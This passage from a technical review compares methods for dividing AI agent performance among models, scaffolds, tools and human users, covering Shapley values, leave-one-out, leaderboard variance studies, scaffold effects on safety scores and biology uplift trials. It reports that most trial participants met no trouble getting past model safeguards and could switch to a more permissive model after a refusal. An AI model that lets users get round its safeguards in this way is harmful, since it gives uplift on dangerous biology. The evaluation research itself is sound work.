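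This split is a fair description of what was needed, but it is easy to misread. The tool raises the agent's score by 40 points, and half of that gain is credited to the model because the tool needs a model to operate it. If a better tool raised the pair's score to 80, the model's Shapley value would rise from 40 to 50 without any change to the model.

Comparing the model with an older one gives a very different answer. Suppose the older model scores 15 alone and 50 with the tool. The players are now the tool and the upgrade to the new model. The upgrade adds 5 points without the tool and 10 with it, so its Shapley value is the average, 7.5, instead of 40. The tool adds 35 points to the older model and 40 to the new one, so its value is 37.5.

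### ShapleyFlow: where an upgrade helps

*Attribution-Based Analysis and Optimization of Modular Agentic Workflows* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the replacement approach in a method called ShapleyFlow. The agent has four roles, each of which calls a language model. Planning breaks the task into steps at the start, reasoning decides what to do next, action writes the command in the right format, and reflection reviews what went wrong when the agent gets stuck. In the baseline, the small open model Llama3-8B fills all four roles. The researchers tested all 16 combinations of keeping Llama3-8B or substituting a different model in each role, so each player is the upgrade of one role.

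They did this for nine models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, on more than 1,500 tasks in seven domains. All nine models are now old, so the useful result today is the pattern across roles rather than any model's score. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the Shapley values in percentage points were as follows.

| Role upgraded | Mathematics | Operating-system tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 3.8 | 7.8 |
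| Reasoning | 13.1 | 45.8 |
| Action | 44.2 | 7.1 |
| Reflection | 4.2 | −0.8 |
| Success rate, baseline to full upgrade | 18.0 to 83.4 | 1.0 to 60.8 |

The action role had the largest value in mathematics for eight of the nine models. The exception, Mistral 7B, scored below the baseline. Reasoning had the largest value in the operating-system tasks for all nine, so the role in which a model contributes most depends on the task. Reflection had little effect on either kind of task. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model's ability to analyze its mistakes may not show up in a success rate.

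They also published the 16 scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 250 algebra problems, so we can compare the Shapley values with two estimates that take less computation.

| Role | Upgraded alone | Returned to baseline in the full upgrade | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | +37.2 | −42.8 | 39.8 |
| Reasoning | +16.4 | −19.6 | 17.7 |
| Reflection | 0.0 | −6.4 | 3.1 |
| Planning | −3.2 | −4.4 | 2.1 |

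Yang and colleagues warn that changing one role at a time can mislead, and the invented study shows how. On these algebra problems, though, changing one role at a time gives the same ranking as the Shapley values with five combinations instead of 16. The interactions are mostly small. Planning has the only change of sign, and upgrading it alone cost just eight of the 250 problems, which could be chance. (The paper describes this drop, from 21.6 to 18.4 percent, as an improvement.)

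The researchers used the Shapley values to build mixed teams, giving each role the model with the highest value for that role. They report that these teams consistently matched the strongest results in their experiments. In mathematics, however, the mixed team solved 83.8 percent of the problems, while Qwen2.5-32B in all four roles solved 86.6 percent. One likely reason is that the researchers calculated each model's values from teams containing only that model and Llama3-8B. None of the 16 combinations paired Claude's reasoning with GPT-4 Turbo's actions, and interactions between different companies' models could raise or lower performance.

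To test how much the baseline matters, Yang and colleagues switched it from Llama3-8B to GPT-3.5 Turbo in a set of robot tasks. The Shapley values changed, as they should, because "off" now meant a better model. The order of the nine models within a role was more stable, with 92 percent of pairs keeping their order for reasoning and 72 percent for planning. This supports using the method to compare models in one role, but it doesn't show that the sizes of the shares stay the same when the baseline changes.

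ShapleyFlow doesn't separate a model from its tools, because the tools are never players. The mathematics agent could call search and calculation tools in all 16 combinations. When a better model in the action role raises the score, some of the gain may come from calling those tools correctly, but the design attributes all of it to the upgrade. A developer can use these values to decide where to spend money on a stronger model, but measuring how much of the 83.4 percent depends on the tools would require runs with the tools switched off.

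### AgentSHAP: which tool changed the answer

*AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025), by contrast, treats the agent's tools as the players and keeps the model on in every run. Horovicz designed the method to show developers which tools matter for a particular request, since logs record only which tools the agent called.

The method first runs the agent with all its tools and keeps the answer. It then runs the agent with a subset *S* of the tools and measures how similar the new answer is to the first. It converts each answer into a vector that represents its meaning and calculates the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. That similarity is v(*S*), so the full set of tools scores 1 by definition.

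This value function measures how much the answer changes, not whether it is correct. If a faulty database leads the agent to a wrong answer, the database gets a high score because removing it changes the answer, even if the new answer is correct. The tools' shares add up to 1 minus the similarity between the answer given with all the tools and the answer given with none, so their total is small when the model can give nearly the same answer unaided.

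To save runs, AgentSHAP first tests leaving out each tool on its own, then tests a random sample of the other subsets. With eight tools and half of the remaining subsets, that takes about 130 runs instead of 256. With 20 tools, half of the subsets would still take more than 500,000 runs, so the user would have to sample a much smaller fraction and accept more error.

Horovicz tested the method with GPT-4o mini and tools from API-Bank, a benchmark with working software tools:

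- Over three repetitions with nine requests and three tools, the sets of scores were very similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.945.
- Removing the highest-scoring tool lowered the similarity to the original answer by 0.67, and removing the lowest-scoring one lowered it by 0.05.
- When Horovicz added four irrelevant tools, such as a music player, the tool that the request called for averaged 0.53 and the irrelevant ones 0.07. The expected tool came first for six of seven requests.
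- With six tools and requests in mathematics, finance and general knowledge, the expected tool came first 86 percent of the time.

These tests show that the scores are repeatable and identify the obvious tool on simple requests. The removal test is weaker evidence than it looks because it checks the scores with the same similarity measure that produced them. For the request to calculate (5 + 6) × 3, the calculator scored between 0.74 and 0.98. GPT-4o mini can normally do that calculation without a tool, so the high score probably reflects a change in the reply more than a loss of ability.

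AgentSHAP never removes the model, so it cannot estimate what the model contributes. To add the model as a player, a researcher would have to decide what happens without it, which again means choosing between assigning a score of zero and substituting an older model. An uplift study would also need a value function based on graded results.

### When leaving one out is enough

Leave-one-out measures the score lost when one component is removed from the full system. Doing this for each of *n* components takes *n* + 1 runs, while exact Shapley values take 2<sup>*n*</sup>. *Agent That Matters* compares the two methods on MetaGPT, a program in which AI agents take the jobs of a software company. On two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP, the product manager agent was a veto player, meaning that the other agents achieved nothing without it. The quality-assurance engineer added almost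 nothing or lowered the score. The paper reports that in hierarchical systems of this kind, leave-one-out was a reliable proxy for Shapley and Banzhaf values, which take more runs to compute.

Lu and colleagues found something similar with teams of four to six agents on tasks in a Minecraft-like game, office work and web research. They ranked the agents by leave-one-out, Shapley and Owen values, then removed them one at a time, starting with the lowest-ranked, and recorded how fast performance fell. The three methods led to nearly the same results. On the game tasks, leave-one-out cost about $53 and the Shapley values $181.

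The agreement is about which agents to remove first, and a method can get that order right but the amounts wrong. In the invented study, leave-one-out gives search 22 points, M 10 and O 4, the same order as their Shapley values of 17, 16 and 11. A developer who wants to drop one component would drop O either way. M's lead over O is also similar, at 6 points by leave-one-out and 5 by Shapley, but search's lead over M is 12 points by leave-one-out and only 1 by Shapley.

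Leave-one-out also fails when components can replace each other. If the agent has two copies of O, removing either one alone doesn't change the score, so leave-one-out assigns zero to both. A developer who removed both for that reason would lower the score by 4 points. Shapley values avoid that particular mistake by giving each copy a positive share.

In MetaGPT, the scores also depended heavily on the choice of off state. When Lu and colleagues replaced the model behind each agent instead of removing the agent, the product manager's score was −0.22. The team needed a product manager, but it did better with the open model Qwen3 Coder 30B in that job than with GPT-4o mini. Replacing the models of the three lowest-scoring agents, including the product manager, raised the share of problems solved from 62 to 79 percent. In teams with a coordinating agent, the coordinator likewise had by far the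 highest score when the researchers removed agents, and usually one of the lowest when they replaced models.

As a shortcut, some researchers ask a language model to read the agents' conversation and estimate how the team would have done without one of them. Lu and colleagues found that, on the game tasks, these estimates ranked the combinations moderately well, but in teams with a coordinator they predicted the actual scores less accurately than a constant guess would have.

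### Objections to the axioms

Most published criticism of Shapley values comes from work on explaining predictions, where the players are the inputs to a statistical model, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. Only some of these objections apply to uplift studies.

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) argues that the uniqueness theorem is less reassuring than it seems, because Shapley's rule is unique only once the cell scores are fixed, and researchers construct those scores in many ways. Some retrain the model without an input, some average over other people's data, and some substitute a fixed value. These methods can give very different results. In a model of diabetes that ignored seven of its ten inputs, one popular method gave credit to the ignored inputs. The paper proposes choosing an explicit baseline value for each input and proves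 a separate uniqueness theorem for this approach.

In an uplift study, researchers can avoid simulating a missing input by running every cell with real participants. They still have to choose what "off" means, and the theorem doesn't determine that choice, so they too should name their baseline.

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) show in *Feature Importance* that when inputs are perfectly correlated, the Shapley value can give a large share to an input that has no effect on the outcome. A factorial study mostly avoids this problem because it assigns M and search at random, which makes the two unrelated by design. The problem would return if someone calculated Shapley values from usage records, where people who use one aid heavily may also use another.

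Kumar and colleagues object mainly to additivity. They quote a game theory textbook that calls it "not nearly so innocent as the other two" axioms (symmetry and dummy), because the sum of two games often has no meaning. In an uplift study the sum usually is meaningful. If graders score a task in two parts, it would be odd for M's share of the total to differ from the sum of its shares of the parts. H. Peyton Young also proved that the same formula follows without additivity, from efficiency, symmetry and marginality. As *Interpretable feature subset selection* (2020) explains, marginality means that a player's share depends only on what it adds to each group. M would have the same share in any study where it added 20, 30, 6 and 10 points, whatever the other scores were. Many people will find marginality easier to accept than additivity, but the formula still splits the joint dividends equally.

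Young's result therefore does not resolve another of Kumar and colleagues' complaints. When an outcome depends entirely on several inputs together, as in a model that multiplies its inputs, the Shapley value gives them all the same share, even if one is much larger than the others. The equal shares then carry no information about the inputs. Equal shares are also uninformative for components that are useless without each other, so a researcher would tell readers more by reporting the joint dividend.

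Efficiency also has critics. Verdinelli and Wasserman question why importance should add up when inputs interact. Sundararajan and Najmi treat efficiency as part of the question, since dividing a total requires shares that sum to it. Both positions are reasonable, and they lead to different reports. A report that divides 44 points among three suppliers needs shares that sum to 44, but one that describes what M does can list M's four gains without making them add up to anything.

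The hardest criticism to answer is that a Shapley value is difficult to interpret. Verdinelli and Wasserman ask what a value of 7.2 means, whereas leave-one-out is the loss from dropping something. Kumar and colleagues make the same point about the effect of an action, because changing one input produces one of the gains in the average, not the average. M's value of 16 is exactly its average gain if the components are added in random order. But, like the main effect, it doesn't describe any actual novice, and withdrawing M would not lower anyone's score by 16. Kumar and colleagues also cite research by Kaur and colleagues in which many data scientists who used a popular Shapley-based tool misunderstood what its numbers represented, yet relied on them to decide whether a model was ready to deploy.

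## Model against scaffold: what crossed benchmark studies found

ShapleyFlow upgraded the roles inside a single agent. Public leaderboards allow a broader comparison, because many teams have run several models in several scaffolds. Two 2026 analyses of such data reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether the model or the scaffold matters more.

### How a grid divides the variance

Four cells of the invented study form a two-by-two grid if we treat search as the only difference between two scaffolds. The novices in these cells have exactly one model, M or O, with or without search.

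| | Without search | With search | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 30 | 50 | 40 |
| O | 26 | 44 | 35 |
| Average | 28 | 47 | 37.5 |

The variance is the average squared distance of the cells from 37.5, which is 96.75. The two model averages each lie 2.5 points from 37.5, so differences between models account for 2.5² = 6.25. The scaffold averages lie 9.5 points away and account for 90.25. The remaining 0.25 is the interaction. In a complete grid with equally weighted cells, the three parts always add up to the total:

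total variance = variance of model averages + variance of scaffold averages + interaction.

The scaffold's share here is 93 percent and the model's is 6 percent. If an older model that scores 12 without search and 24 with it replaces O, the model's share rises to 64 percent and the scaffold's falls to 34 percent, with 2 percent for the interaction. M's scores, including its 20-point gain from search, are the same in both grids. The shares changed because the second grid contains a weaker model.

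### Two opposite results

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that for long tasks and models of similar strength, the scaffold often matters more than the model. They tested GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 because the three had almost the same score on a public coding leaderboard. Each model attempted the same 100 tasks twice in each of three scaffolds, which ranged from a minimal one with no retries or checks to a full one that monitored and corrected the agent. The tasks came from the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues that an agent solves by writing a patch that passes hidden tests.

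| Percentage solved | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a scaffold moved the score by 2.5 to 5 points. The variance across scaffolds for one model averaged 18.48 squared points, 7.8 times the average variance of 2.37 across models in one scaffold.

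Both averages include the interaction between model and scaffold. Dividing the grid as above gives 0.56 (3 percent) for models, 16.67 (88 percent) for scaffolds and 1.81 (9 percent) for the interaction. So about three quarters of the apparent difference between models within a scaffold is interaction or noise.

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analyzed 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified and 143 runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents do in a computer terminal. Bulut used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of test takers and the difficulty of questions together. Each run has an ability with three parts:

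log-odds of solving a task = constant + model + scaffold + pair − difficulty of the task.

The pair term is whatever the model and scaffold do not explain separately, so it includes their interaction and any other difference between runs. On SWE-bench Verified, Bulut also fitted the equation to a smaller "connected core" of runs, in which every model appears with at least two scaffolds and every scaffold with at least two models.

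| Data | Model | Scaffold | Pair or interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' grid, 9 cells | 3% | 88% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, connected core, 35 runs | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 runs | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, connected core, 98 runs | 91% | 5% | 4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 runs | 88% | 8% | 4% |

### Do the three models differ at all?

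Zhang and colleagues ran each cell twice, and the two runs never differed by more than one task. The gaps between models are therefore repeatable on those 100 tasks, but they might not hold on a different 100.

McNemar's test compares two systems on the same tasks using only the tasks that exactly one of them solved. In either run, the largest gap between two models in the same scaffold was five tasks. A gap of five is most significant when the better model solved every task the other did, plus five more. Even then, two equal models would produce a split that lopsided 2 × (1/2)<sup>5</sup> = 6.25 percent of the time, so no gap between models within a single run could reach the usual 5 percent threshold.

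The actual evidence is probably weaker, since each model usually solves some tasks that the other fails. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared neighboring entries in the top thirty of SWE-bench Verified and found that a typical pair disagreed on 61 of the 500 tasks. At that rate, two models would disagree on about 12 tasks in 100, and the gap between their scores would have a standard error of √12 ≈ 3.5 points. The largest gaps between models in the three scaffolds, 3, 2.5 and 5 points, are all less than one and a half standard errors. Three equally able models would show a variance of about 4 squared points on average by chance alone, which is more than the 2.37 in the grid.

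The evidence for the scaffold effect is much stronger. Its gaps of 8.5 to 13 points are about two and a half to four standard errors, and every model improved at both steps. But the ratio of 7.8 is not a useful estimate of how much more the scaffold matters, because its denominator could be entirely noise.

Zhang and colleagues also report that the order of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons between scaffolds. Six is the maximum, because at least two of the three scaffolds must agree on the order of any two models, which leaves at most two reversals for each of the three pairs of models. If coin tosses had decided every order, there would be 4.5 reversals on average. Three of the six reversals depend on a half-point lead, which is one task in one of the two runs. The reversals are good evidence that 100 tasks are too few to rank these three models, but weak evidence that each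 model suits a different scaffold.

### Why the shares disagree

Most of the conflict comes from the choice of models. Zhang and colleagues picked three models with nearly equal scores and ran them in scaffolds they had designed to be very different. Bulut's SWE-bench runs date from October 2023 to September 2026, and their scores range from 0.4 to 79.2 percent. If Zhang and colleagues had used models whose average scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, and the scaffold and interaction variances had stayed the same, the model would have accounted for 100 / (100 + 16.67 + 1.81) = 84 percent of the variance and the scaffold for 14 percent. Those shares are close to Bulut's result for the connected core.

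Bulut's log-odds scale also affects the comparison, because it gives more weight to differences among very weak systems. On that scale, an increase from 1 to 5 percent is ten times as large as one from 50 to 54 percent, though both are 4 points. Using variance exaggerates the contrast further because it squares differences. In Bulut's SWE-bench core, the model variance is six times the scaffold variance, but the standard deviation across models is only about two and a half times the one across scaffolds.

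Liu and colleagues fitted model and scaffold effects directly to the percentage scores of a similar core and found that the scaffold effects spanned 37.6 points and the model effects 47.9. They describe the two ranges as of the same order and warn against reading them as shares of variance. The analysis used only seven models and ten scaffolds, so one unusual entry could change either range considerably.

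Bulut's results contradict the general claim that scaffolds matter more than models, but not the narrower claim that they matter more when the models are of similar strength. Liu and colleagues' figures support the narrower claim. The top thirty entries on SWE-bench Verified spanned 8.8 points, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores alone spanned 29.8 points across nine scaffolds. An evaluator should therefore worry more about the scaffold when comparing M with a close competitor such as O than when comparing M with a model from three years ago.

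To estimate how much each factor matters, Bulut left out runs and predicted their scores from other runs with the same model or the same scaffold. On Terminal-Bench, when both the model and the scaffold appeared in other runs, the predictions were off by 4.1 points on average, compared with 4.9 points when using only the average of the same model's other runs. On SWE-bench Verified, the corresponding errors were 7.4 and 7.2 points, so knowing the scaffold did not help. These errors are for a wide range of models, and they would be too large to rank Zhang and colleagues' three models.

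### When most models appear in one scaffold

Suppose model A solves 40 percent of tasks in scaffold X and model B solves 60 percent in scaffold Y. The 20-point difference could come from the models, the scaffolds or both. Running A in Y as well would separate the two effects, at least for A.

Researchers can also compare models A and C through a third model, B, if A and B have both run in scaffold X and B and C have both run in scaffold Y. This works provided that the scaffolds' effects do not depend on the model. Statisticians call a design connected when chains like this one link all of its models and scaffolds.

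Most of the SWE-bench leaderboard offers little help in separating a model's contribution from its scaffold's. Of Bulut's 111 models, 93 appear in only one scaffold, and 39 of the 65 scaffolds ran with only one model. Many runs are the only evidence for both their model and their scaffold. The fitted equation still divides such a run's ability between the two, in roughly the proportions it estimated for the whole leaderboard, 53 to 38 to 9. That division comes from the statistical assumptions and shouldn't be read as a finding about the run.

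Bulut's connected core contains only 35 runs, covering ten models and ten scaffolds. Restricting the analysis to these runs lowers the scaffold's share from 38 to 14 percent.

The smaller set gives imprecise estimates. The 95 percent interval runs from 54 to 93 percent for the model's share and from 2 to 39 percent for the scaffold's, which includes the 38 percent from the full data. The set may also be unrepresentative, because models that many teams tried tend to be older and more popular than the rest. Terminal-Bench gives better evidence, because 29 of its 55 models appear in more than one scaffold and its maintainers ran many models in a scaffold of their own. The interval for the model's share on Terminal-Bench is 82 to 93 percent, and restricting the analysis to the connected core hardly changes the result.

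Bulut also checked the model effects by estimating them without any of the runs in the maintainers' scaffold. For 25 models, these estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the models' abilities in that scaffold, so a model that does well in other teams' scaffolds usually does well in the maintainers' scaffold too.

Errors in the records can also look like interactions between model and scaffold. Two SWE-bench runs had damaged result files, including one that reported solving 69.6 percent of the tasks but listed every task as unsolved. Bulut excluded both. Including them would have raised the pair variance from 0.29 to 1.67, because a good model that scores zero in a good scaffold appears to be a very poor match for it.

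### Whether the best scaffold depends on the model

In both of Bulut's data sets, an equation that only adds the model's effect to the scaffold's fits significantly worse than one that also includes a term for each model-scaffold pair, so the separate effects do not explain everything. Liu and colleagues tested nine interactions on SWE-bench Verified and found six significant after correcting for the number of tests. In the clearest case, an agent from the company EPAM did better than another scaffold, Agentless, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but worse with GPT-4o. The two gaps differed by 15.1 points.

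That example is less solid than its *p*-value below 0.001 suggests. EPAM's score with Claude is the average of three submissions, which solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks. By Bulut's figures, EPAM's agent trailed Agentless by about 12 points with GPT-4o, which leaves it only a few points ahead with Claude. If only the lowest submission counted, Agentless would be ahead with both models. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their test accounts for the choice of tasks but not for changes between scaffold versions.

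*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) avoids some of these problems with a controlled experiment. Its tasks came from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace registered the hypotheses in advance, then ran five models in three scaffolds, with three attempts at each of 139 questions. In the simplest scaffold, ReAct, the model alternated between reasoning and using tools. The second had separate planner, actor and rater roles, and the third had the model write a complete plan before carrying it out.

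Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. On the easier questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold did shrink, from 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so the strongest of the three models gained as much from a good scaffold as the weakest. GPT-5.5 had a gap of only 6 points on the harder questions. Noise alone would produce some gap between the best and worst of three scores.

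Opus's 28-point gap, from 56 percent with ReAct to 84 percent with the planner, actor and rater, depends on two decisions:

- It leaves out attempts that failed because of an error in Anthropic's web-fetching service. If they count as wrong answers, the gap is 14 points. The larger figure is closer to what the scaffolds can do when the service works, but it may be too generous if the error was more common on questions that needed more browsing.
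- ReAct had a different set of tools. It used a web browser that keeps its state between steps, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. The comparison therefore mixes the agent's way of working with its tools.

The two scaffolds with identical tools allow a cleaner comparison. For Opus, their estimated advantages over ReAct were almost equal, at 1.20 and 1.29 on the log-odds scale, so most of the 28 points could come from the tools. On the easier questions, however, Haiku got only 22.6 percent correct when it planned everything first, clearly worse than with the planner, actor and rater, and a difference in tools cannot explain that gap.

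Starace had also planned to let the models use extended reasoning but turned it off to save money. A scaffold that makes a model write a plan might add less to a model that already reasons at length before it acts.

### More tasks or more scaffolds

If a model's advantage depends on the scaffold, testing it on more tasks in that scaffold will measure the wrong thing more precisely. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, express this with a measure of how well a ranking of models would hold up under other scaffolds and tasks. It runs from 0 to 1. As the number of tasks grows without limit, it approaches

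V<sub>model</sub> / (V<sub>model</sub> + V<sub>interaction</sub> / *n*),

where each V is a variance and *n* is the number of scaffolds. Taking the variances in Zhang and colleagues' grid at face value, a ranking from a single scaffold could never exceed 0.56 / (0.56 + 1.81) = 0.24. With Bulut's variances for Terminal-Bench, one scaffold would be enough to reach 2.40 / (2.40 + 0.10) = 0.96.

Hardy and colleagues applied the method to nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs many models in more than one scaffold. Rankings of complete systems, each a model paired with a scaffold, had a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99. Rankings of the models alone had a reliability of 0.15 to 0.84, which unlimited extra tasks would have raised by at most 0.10. Across all nine benchmarks, the analysis gave about even odds that the variance between models was larger than the variance between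 scaffolds. This result differs from the two earlier ones, which came from other selections of models and scaffolds.

### Price and performance

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues used the same leaderboard and included the cost of each run. In the strongest cases, switching from a general scaffold to one built for the benchmark gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the price. They also found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in performance than models did.

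For the second result, they predicted accuracy from the benchmark and the price of the run, then compared how much adding either the model or the scaffold improved the prediction. This is a reasonable way to study what a fixed budget buys, but that is a different question from what makes an agent capable. The price of a run depends heavily on the model, so holding price constant removes some of the difference between strong and weak models before the model is added to the prediction. Scaffold effects could also fit the data more flexibly, because most scaffolds ran on only one benchmark and could have an effect specific to it, while each model had to have the same effect on every benchmark.

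Changing the scaffold affected model rankings more on some benchmarks than on others. On GAIA, two models had only a 58 percent chance of keeping their order when the scaffold changed, close to the 50 percent expected from random ordering. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, models mostly kept their order.

### Measured safety

Scaffolds can also change a model's behavior. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave six models questions about social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (flattering the user's opinions) and refusing harmless or harmful requests. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, producing 60,112 scored answers. The first scaffold was ReAct, the second added a critic that reviewed the answer, and the third, map-reduce, split the question into parts for separate calls to the model and combined the results.

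The average share of safe answers fell by 0.8 percentage points with ReAct, 0.8 with the critic and 7.3 with map-reduce. ReAct's effect was small partly because the models used a tool in only about a quarter of its runs. In the rest, they answered much as they would have without the scaffold.

Gringras attributes 0.5 percent of the variance in outcomes to the choice of scaffold. This figure isn't directly comparable with Bulut's 14 percent because the two shares have different denominators. Bulut's is a share of the differences in ability between runs, while Gringras's is a share of the variance in individual safe or unsafe answers, most of which comes from the questions and the models. The average rates of safe answers in the four conditions (75.9, 75.1, 75.0 and 68.6 percent) have a variance of about 9 squared points, whereas individual answers that are safe about 74 percent of the time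 have a variance of about 1,900. A 7-point loss in one condition therefore accounts for only half a percent of the variance in answers.

The effects on some models were also much larger than the averages. With map-reduce, DeepSeek V3.2 lost 37.8 points on the truthfulness questions. On sycophancy, Claude Opus 4.6's rate of independent answers fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4's rose by 18.8, while the average across models changed by only 0.4.

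Much of the loss with map-reduce came from the way it divided the questions, because most of the calls that handled the parts did not include the multiple-choice options. Gringras tested a version with the options restored on 200 bias and truthfulness questions. Opus gave 189 safe answers when asked directly, 157 with the original map-reduce, and 186 with the options restored. Restoring the options recovered between 40 and 91 percent of the loss for four of the five models tested, but it did not help Llama 4. So part of the apparent decline in safety came from changing the questions the models were asked.

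### A scaffold is a bundle too

Zhang and colleagues' improved scaffold differs from the minimal one in about ten ways, including a shorter memory with summaries of earlier steps, fewer tools with briefer descriptions, clearer error messages and automatic retries. Together these changes added 4.8 points on average. The full scaffold also has self-checks, detection of repeated actions and the ability to return to an earlier state, which together added another 5.2 points. It used a quarter fewer tokens than the minimal scaffold, so higher token use does not explain the gain. The grid cannot show which of the changes mattered, or how much code execution adds, because the agents could run code in all three scaffolds.

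The leaderboard analyses have the same limit. Gundlach and colleagues say their data are too coarse to distinguish the parts of a scaffold, and Bulut treats all versions of a scaffold as one. Separating the parts' effects requires a factorial experiment like the one in *More Is Not Always Better*, which switched five parts of an agent on and off.

Zhang and colleagues cite one result for a single component. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, adding an assistant agent specialized for search raised scores by 2.1 to 2.2 points with everything else unchanged. They present this as evidence of an interaction because the addition reversed the order of two models. But a component that helps every model by almost the same amount can reverse the order of two models only if they were nearly tied or if only one of them received it.

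Researchers would need to switch search on and off within each combination of model and scaffold to measure what search adds and whether that depends on the model. This would double Zhang and colleagues' grid from nine cells to 18, and adding a switch for code execution would double it again to 36.

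## What trials with human participants can say about a single model

Doubling a grid of agent runs from 18 cells to 36 takes only more computing time. In a trial with people, researchers have to recruit, train and supervise everyone in the extra arms, so most such trials have just two. A two-arm trial can't easily isolate the effect of one developer's model when people in the treatment arm can use several companies' models, as in two prominent biology trials of 2026.

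### Access to several companies' models

Hong and colleagues, mostly at the research nonprofit Active Site, gave 153 novices five laboratory tasks to do alone over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The main outcome was success at all three of the core tasks. Four people with models succeeded (5.2 percent), as did five without (6.6 percent), a ratio of 0.79 with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could therefore have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

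The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4 and 18.8 percent. They calculate that, at the rates they observed, the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Active Site notes in its summary that one or two lucky participants could have swung the result. The results for separate tasks are more informative. The arm with models did better on four of the five tasks, by 3 to 14 percentage points, and worse on one by 2 points, though none of these differences was statistically significant. After seeing the data, the researchers added an analysis that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that models multiply the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore likely and a very large one unlikely, at least for novices using models from mid-2025.

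The other trial, which Zhang and colleagues ran at Scale AI and SecureBio, found a much larger effect on tasks done at a computer. It had 57 participants, eight sets of biology questions and coding problems, and time limits of up to 13 hours. In the control condition, participants could use the internet but not AI. In the treatment condition, they could also use any number of models from a list that included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Accuracy rose from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The paper describes this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87), and accuracy rose by a factor of about three and a half.

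The effect is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, but the evidence for six of the eight task sets comes from the same ten people, none with a science background. They alternated between working with and without models in a fixed pattern instead of a random one. They could have carried knowledge from a task with models into a later one without them, which would make the models look less useful than they were. The other 47 participants had science or engineering backgrounds, and each typically did one coding task in a randomly assigned condition.

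Both trials estimate how much the whole set of models adds to internet access, so neither can show how much of the uplift came from one company's models. For example, each company's models alone might have been enough to produce the 13.5-point gap that Hong and colleagues found on the cell-culture task. If so, removing one company's models would not have changed the gap.

Usage records don't show which company's models helped. In Hong and colleagues' trial, OpenAI's models generated 41.7 percent of the tokens, Google's 32.6 percent and Anthropic's 25.7 percent. But a long wrong answer uses more tokens than a short correct one, and if one company's models had been unavailable, participants could have asked another's the same questions. Heavier users were not detectably more successful on the cell-culture task, although the estimate was imprecise (odds ratio 1.39, interval 0.71 to 2.73).

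Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through Zhang and colleagues' data collection, so they examined it separately. They report that adding it had no significant effect on the results. But only 11 percent of participants used it, so the comparison could have revealed only a very large difference. Those participants also chose to use it, so the comparison would not have shown what caused any difference.

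Hong and colleagues' participants reached their tools through a custom browser page. Randomly choosing which company's model appeared first on each person's page would have been a small change, and it could have produced some randomized evidence about individual companies' models. If the order had changed which model 30 percent of participants mainly used, and one company's model raised success rates by 10 percentage points more than another's, the groups would have differed by 3 points. That difference is too small to detect with 77 people but might be detectable in a large online study.

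### Scores of models working alone

Zhang and colleagues also tested individual models on the tasks without a novice. On many task sets, the best model alone did better than the novices who had models. On a test of molecular-biology methods, models alone scored 0.49, compared with 0.25 for novices with models and 0.33 for experts with the internet. Novices with models did better on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, scoring 0.28 compared with 0.21 for the best model alone.

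These scores don't establish which model helped the novices, because the comparison removes the person, who is a component of the system. It also replaces access to several models with access to one and, for most of the task sets, replaces hours of work with a single prompt. A model that explains its reasoning well might help a novice more than one that scores higher on its own. The 0.49 does suggest that novices failed to get, or failed to accept, some correct answers that were available to them. A developer should therefore expect the uplift from the same model to grow as people get better at using it.

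Refusals have different consequences in the two settings. On the longest task, two of the four models that worked alone refused most or all of the requests, and each refusal counted as zero. If one model refused a novice's request, the novice could ask another. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6 percent of treated participants gave no indication of difficulty getting past safeguards. That is worrying for the industry as a whole, but it doesn't show that any one company's safeguards failed, since a participant may have used whichever model was most permissive.

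### One company's model against the internet

A two-arm trial can isolate one company's product if the treatment arm gets only that product. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) used this design with ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a biology lab, all of whom attempted a harmless three-day procedure. Five had the internet without AI. The other five had the internet and OpenAI's o1, and were encouraged to use its "deep research" mode, which searches the web at length and writes a report.

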